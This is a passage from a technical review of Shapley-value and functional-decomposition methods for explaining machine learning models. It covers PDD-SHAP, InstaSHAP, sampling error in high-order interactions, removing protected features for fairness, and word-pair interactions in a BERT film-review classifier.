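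3. Do the same for each pair, subtracting the constant and the two fitted main effects, and continue up to a chosen order k.
4. To explain a case, evaluate the fitted components and divide each one equally among its features.

The last step doesn't use the original model at all. Training is the expensive part, because each component takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 model evaluations. Gevaert and Saeys compared run times for up to 1,000 explanations of boosted trees. They give no unit, so only the ratios are informative:

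| Dataset | Features | Fastest of three existing methods | KernelSHAP | PDD-SHAP of order 2, training | PDD-SHAP of order 2, explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 10 | 68 | 239 | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| Abalone | 9 | 109 | 169 | 4.6 | 0.02 |
| German credit | 20 | 73 | 1,125 | 12.4 | 0.04 |
| Superconductors | 82 | 97 | 2,141 | 120 | 0.18 |

With 82 features there are 3,321 pairs, and training alone took longer than the fastest existing method. In that case, the new method saves time only if we need more explanations. At order 2, its Shapley values agreed well with those from an existing sampling method, with R² close to 0.9 or higher on most datasets. On the abalone data, agreement kept improving above order 2.

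PDD-SHAP ignores interactions above order k, whereas the interaction indices assign them to smaller sets. For the four-feature example with k = 2, it would give Shapley values of 4, 3, 0 and 0, which add up to 7 instead of 13. Gevaert and Saeys argue that larger interactions have less effect on Shapley values because the formula divides each interaction by the number of features in it. This is true for each feature's share, but the shares add up to the whole interaction, so ignoring an interaction of any order removes its full value from the total.

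*InstaSHAP* describes a way to learn all the components together. It trains a GAM of order k by choosing the functions φ_T that minimise the average, over inputs x and random sets S, of

[ v(S) − sum, over all sets T inside S with at most k features, of φ_T(x_T) ]²

Training samples the sets S with the same weights as KernelSHAP and uses an observational v. Ordinary GAM training always includes every component, so it can't distinguish between two decompositions with the same total. Here, a component counts only when all of its features are in S, so the components must be right for smaller sets too. Suppose the features are independent and the model stores 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2 as −2x1 + x2 + 4x1(x2 + 1). When S = {1}, the target is 2x1 but only −2x1 is available, so the error is large. Training with these sets therefore purifies the components automatically, and the equal-division formula then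 gives Shapley values directly.

FastSHAP, an earlier method, trains a network to output Shapley values directly and lets each value depend on all the features. InstaSHAP estimated Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP in simulations with ten features. Those simulations used functions with a limited order of interaction, which suits InstaSHAP because it assumes such a limit. In the four-feature example with k = 2, InstaSHAP would also give the values 4, 3, 0 and 0, because no function of one or two features can predict any of the four-way interaction.

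We can check whether low order is a reasonable assumption by seeing how well the GAM predicts:

| Task | Original model | GAM of order 1 | GAM with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals, relative squared error | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Forest cover type, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

For the two tabular datasets, a GAM with a few interactions did slightly better than the neural network. For the bird photographs, a component could depend on one image patch or on a block of up to 3 × 3 patches. Even with the largest blocks, the additive model did 18 percentage points worse than the neural network.

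*InstaSHAP* takes the gap at order 1 as strong evidence that Shapley values oversimplify the image model. The image model probably relies on interactions between distant patches or among many patches. But the gap is between two separately trained models, so it doesn't measure how much the Shapley values leave out. As the paper acknowledges, a different GAM design might do better.

### Errors from too little data

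A faster algorithm evaluates fewer sets, but each v(S) is still an average estimated from a sample. Bordt and von Luxburg tested how much the estimation error matters with a function whose components are known. Their checkerboard function divides the range of each of k features into numbered bands and returns 0 or 1, depending on whether the sum of the band numbers is even or odd. With k = 2, it looks like a chessboard. Apart from a constant, its only component involves all k features.

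They estimated all the components for ten features, using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples for each average and repeating the test on five random datasets. With enough samples, they recovered a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but estimating its size precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates included lower-order effects that the function doesn't have.

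A rough calculation shows how estimation error grows with order. With a million samples, an average of zeros and ones has a standard error of about 0.0005. A dividend of order s combines 2^s such averages, so if their errors were independent, its standard error would be √(2^s) times as large. That is about 0.0014 for three features and 0.0057 for seven, both small next to a true interaction of about 0.5. However, seven features have 127 nonempty subsets, each with its own error, and their standard errors add up to about 0.24, compared with 0.007 for three features. A chart that adds up effects of the same order can therefore show substantial interaction that is entirely noise.

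The same thing happened with a real model, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the commuting data. With 500 samples per average, the explanation contained spurious interactions of orders 4 and 5, some of which disappeared with 5,000. The main effects were already precise with 500 samples. Using all 133,549 people instead of 5,000 samples changed the bars in the chart very little, even though many of the smaller high-order terms behind them were still imprecise with 5,000.

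We could avoid this error by treating the background sample as part of the definition of v, which makes an explanation relative to 100 particular applicants exact. But if another 100 applicants from the same population would give different interactions, there seems to be little reason to care about the interactions from the first 100.

### What is practical today

With up to about 15 features, we can evaluate v on every set, which takes 32,768 evaluations for 15 features. Tsai and colleagues did this for both of their datasets, including one with 17 features, to get reference values. At this size, we can choose between indices by their interpretation, because computing them is feasible. The background sample is then the main source of error, which we can check by repeating the calculation with a different sample. Main effects, pairs and strong three-way interactions should persist. If a term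 of order 5 changes sign, we shouldn't report it.

With more features, computing main effects and pairwise dividends is still practical for almost any tabular model. For 30 features and 1,000 background cases, it takes less than half a million model evaluations. We can also compute higher-order terms for shallow tree ensembles, but with correlated features we should check whether the software uses branch weights or a background sample. For other models, we usually have to estimate Shapley values and maximum-order interaction terms by sampling, so it's worth running the estimate twice with different random sets.

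Complete decompositions are infeasible for long texts. Sparse methods can suggest which interactions matter, and we can then test a suggested pair directly. We run the model four times, with both words, with each word alone and with neither, to get the pair's exact discrete derivative in that context.

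## What the decompositions show in trained models

For a trained model with about ten features, we can estimate every component of the decomposition and see how much of the model's output comes from interactions. The published examples are mostly small models from 2022 and 2023: tree ensembles, nearest-neighbour classifiers and an early language model.

### The average degree of interaction

In 2023, Bordt and von Luxburg proposed a single number for the amount of interaction in a model. They use the components from the interventional value function and weight the order of each component by its absolute size:

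average degree = E[ sum over S of |S| × |f_S(x_S)| ] / E[ sum over S of |f_S(x_S)| ]

E denotes the average over the data. Their formula includes the constant, but we omit it so that a GAM without interactions has a degree of exactly 1. In the four-feature example, the components have absolute sizes of 2, 1, 4 and 6 at every input, so the average degree is (2 + 1 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 6)/13, or about 2.7. Weighting by variance instead gives 181/57, or about 3.2, which is the sum of the total Sobol' indices divided by the total variance.

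The experiments compared a GAM without interactions, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on four datasets. Two came from the 2016 Californian census survey, one on commuting times and one on the incomes of 152,149 people. The others covered 1,000 German credit applicants and 150 iris flowers. Cutting the credit data from 20 features to 10 caused no observed loss of accuracy.

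The degree of interaction varied a lot between classifiers but was only loosely related to accuracy. The GAMs were fairly accurate on every dataset, though on the more complex ones at least one model with interactions usually did slightly better. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree of interaction and tended to be less accurate than the GAM. With only sixteen models, the results can do no more than suggest that some interaction is necessary for the best accuracy and that a model can have much more than it needs.

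The nearest-neighbour result arises because the classifier relies on similar cases, and similarity depends on all the features together. Each feature's effect therefore depends on the others, even if the outcome itself follows a simple pattern.

A high degree can also come from many tiny terms. For one person in the commuting data, the absolute main effects of the nearest-neighbour classifier add up to about 0.69. Many of the four-way interactions are only a few thousandths, but there are 210 of them. If they average 0.003 in absolute value, they add up to 0.63, nearly as much as the main effects. We could show this person the main effects and a few pairwise interactions, but a list of the rest would be too long to read.

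Bordt and von Luxburg point out that we can also explain this classifier by showing the cases behind a prediction, which for the credit data are the 25 most similar applicants. A declined applicant could check whether the comparison is reasonable, but would not learn from the list what to change.

The output scale may explain some of the differences between classifiers. A logistic GAM has degree 1 in log-odds but a higher degree in probabilities, and random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers normally output probabilities.

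The colon cancer model of Nohara and colleagues (2022) had less prominent interactions. They ranked main effects and pairwise interactions by their standard deviation across patients. The ten largest terms included all seven main effects and three interactions, each involving age:

| Term | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.763 |
| Bilirubin | 0.115 |
| Triglycerides | 0.097 |
| Triglycerides and age | 0.083 |
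| Body mass index | 0.074 |
| Body mass index and age | 0.064 |
| Smoking | 0.061 |
| Sex | 0.054 |
| Bilirubin and age | 0.044 |
| Diabetes | 0.033 |

Age by itself dominates the ranking, but the interaction between triglycerides and age is larger than the main effect of smoking. The ranking describes the population, so an interaction that is small overall can still matter for an individual patient, as it did for the patients in their twenties, where it cancelled the effect of bilirubin.

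### A Sunday morning in the bicycle data

Hiabu and colleagues (2023) decomposed a boosted-tree model of bicycle rentals and plotted the components for hour, temperature and working day. The main effect of hour peaks at commuting times, and rentals rise with temperature. Working day has no main effect, but it interacts strongly with hour. On working days, people rent more bicycles in the morning and fewer at night and around noon.

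Temperature matters slightly more in the afternoon and on days off. The interaction between hour and temperature is also stronger on days off than on working days. This is a three-way interaction, and an explanation limited to pairs would have no separate term for it.

Suppose we want to explain the prediction for 8 a.m. on a Sunday. The main effect of hour includes a commuting peak because it averages over all days, and the interaction with working day removes some or all of that peak. If the two terms were +100 and −100 rentals, the Shapley values would be +50 for hour and −50 for working day. The decomposition shows that the model expects no commuting peak on a Sunday, whereas someone who saw only the Shapley values might think that the early hour had raised the prediction and the day off had lowered it.

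### Removing a protected feature

Hiabu and colleagues remove a protected feature such as sex from a trained model by dropping every component that contains it, which is the same as averaging the feature out. Let U be the protected features and V all the others. Averaging the model over the marginal distribution of U, with V held fixed, gives the interventional v(V). By Möbius inversion, v(V) is the sum of the components for all subsets of V. This sum omits only the components that contain a feature in U, so dropping them leaves exactly the averaged model.

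Subtracting the feature's Shapley value instead would leave part of its interactions in the prediction. For f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2 with independent features, dropping the components that contain x2 leaves 2x1, which is 2 at (1, 1). Subtracting x2's Shapley value of 3 from the prediction of 7 leaves 4, which includes half of the interaction and so still depends on x2.

The identity needs no causal assumptions, but its use for fairness assumes that the protected features may influence the others and not the reverse. If we could set everyone's working hours to 40, for example, the proportion of men and women would stay the same. The model's average output would then be its average over sex in the whole population, which is v(V). The assumption is plausible for sex but harder to defend for marital status, which long working hours might affect.

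We can check the method on a simplified version of the salary simulation. Suppose half the workers are men, who each work 40 hours, and half are women, who each work 30. Salary is one unit per hour, plus 20 units for men.

| Model | Man | Woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours and sex | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Refitted without sex | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Components with sex dropped | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The refitted model estimates the average salary among people with the same hours, which is the observational v({hours}). Dropping the sex components of an observational decomposition would therefore also leave a gap of 30, so the method has to use the interventional decomposition.

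The gap that remains after dropping the sex components also depends on which model the learning algorithm happened to produce. The model 3 × hours − 60 predicts 60 for every man and 30 for every woman, just like the original, but it does not use sex. Its sex components are all zero, so dropping them leaves the gap at 30. A model halfway between the two, 2 × hours − 30 plus 10 for men, would leave a gap of 20. The data give no basis for choosing among these models, because hours are a perfect proxy for sex.

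Real proxies are rarely perfect, and variation in hours among men and among women helps an algorithm separate the effect of sex from the effect of hours. Still, the method removes only what the model computes from the protected feature. If dropping the feature barely changes the gap, sex may matter little, or the model may have learned its effect through hours.

The evidence from real data is limited. On the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting whether someone has a high income, the median gap between men's and women's predictions was 0.13 with the full model. Refitting the model without sex as a feature reduced the gap to 0.07, and dropping components reduced it to 0.05. Hiabu and colleagues don't report a margin of error for this 0.02 difference or the accuracy of the reduced models. They acknowledge not knowing the causal structure of the data, so we can't tell what the gap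 should have been.

The reduced model shows what an individual's prediction would be with sex averaged out. This is useful to a woman whom a lender has refused. If the reduced model also led to a refusal, that wouldn't show that the lender's decision was fair, because the remaining features could still reflect the effects of discrimination.

### Word pairs in film reviews

Interactions are easier to recognise in text, where we can compare them with the meaning of the words. Tsai and colleagues (2022) explained a film-review classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model. The classifier used the first two sentences of each review to predict the probability that the review was positive, and was right 82% of the time. For each review, they sampled 4,000 sets of words, deleted the words outside each set, and used the classifier's predictions to estimate order-2 Faith-Shap values.

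One review begins "I have Never forgot this movie". Individually, "Never" and "forgot" have attributions of −0.163 and −0.254, but their interaction is 0.818. Together they contribute about 0.40, excluding their interactions with other words. The classifier has apparently learned that the two words form a positive phrase.

Shapley values would hide most of this. If we use only the 15 largest terms in the paper and divide each interaction equally among its words, "Never" gets about 0.19 and "forgot" about 0.11. Both are positive, so a reader might conclude that the classifier treats "forgot" as praise.

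The other two indices give this pair even larger values, 1.077 and 1.166. These values can exceed 1, even though v is a probability, because both indices average discrete derivatives, which combine four values of v. Since the text with both words scores at most 1, a derivative can exceed 1 only if the score with neither word is greater than the sum of the two scores with just one word. Adding either word alone must therefore lower the score in some contexts. This supports the negative single-word attributions without relying on the Faith-Shap fit, although both values are sampling estimates.

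The paper highlights one pair in each of five reviews. It prints two sets of Faith-Shap values, which differ for four of the pairs without explanation:

| Word pair | Faith-Shap, main text | Faith-Shap, appendix | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, forgot | 0.818 | 0.818 | 1.077 | 1.166 |
| only, good | −0.375 | −0.243 | −0.450 | −0.280 |
| headache, instead | 0.396 | 0.252 | 0.268 | 0.333 |
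| appalling, waste | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.298 | 0.293 |
| blown, away | 0.283 | 0.293 | 0.345 | 0.318 |

All the estimates agree on the signs, so the signs are probably more reliable than the sizes. Integrated Hessians, the gradient-based method, gave very different results. "Never" and "forgot" were not among its 15 largest terms for the first review. In another review, its largest term by far was the interaction of a full stop with itself.

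A positive interaction between two negative words can indicate redundancy or a reversal of sign, and we need the single-word terms to tell which. In the appendix, "headache" has an attribution of −0.205 and "instead" has −0.321. Adding their interaction of 0.252 gives −0.274, so the phrase is still negative, but less so than the sum of its words. With "Never" and "forgot", the interaction is large enough to make the phrase positive.

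These examples show that an interaction term can correct a misleading impression of one prediction. Tsai and colleagues chose them because they were interesting, though, so we don't know how often such large interactions occur. Deleting words also produces odd texts that may be unlike any in the classifier's training data.

### Do interaction terms help people?

No published study seems to compare how well people understand a model, or make decisions, when they are shown interaction terms rather than one number per feature. In the studies above, the researchers interpreted the explanations themselves. *Beyond TreeSHAP* still called for such studies with users in 2024. Bordt and von Luxburg note that researchers have tried ordinary Shapley values in tasks with human decision-makers, and that this use is much debated.

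The three lending models with the same Shapley values would make a good test. Participants could see either the Shapley values or the separate terms, both measured against an applicant with neither factor. They would then say how much paying down the debt would reduce the log-odds, which is 2, 4 or 0 depending on the model.

People who see only the Shapley values would have to guess. Those who see the separate terms could get the answer by adding the main effect of utilisation to the interaction, but they may not know to do this. The experiment would also need larger models. With ten features, an explanation of order 2 can contain 55 numbers instead of 10, and people might do worse with all 55 than with a short, incomplete list.
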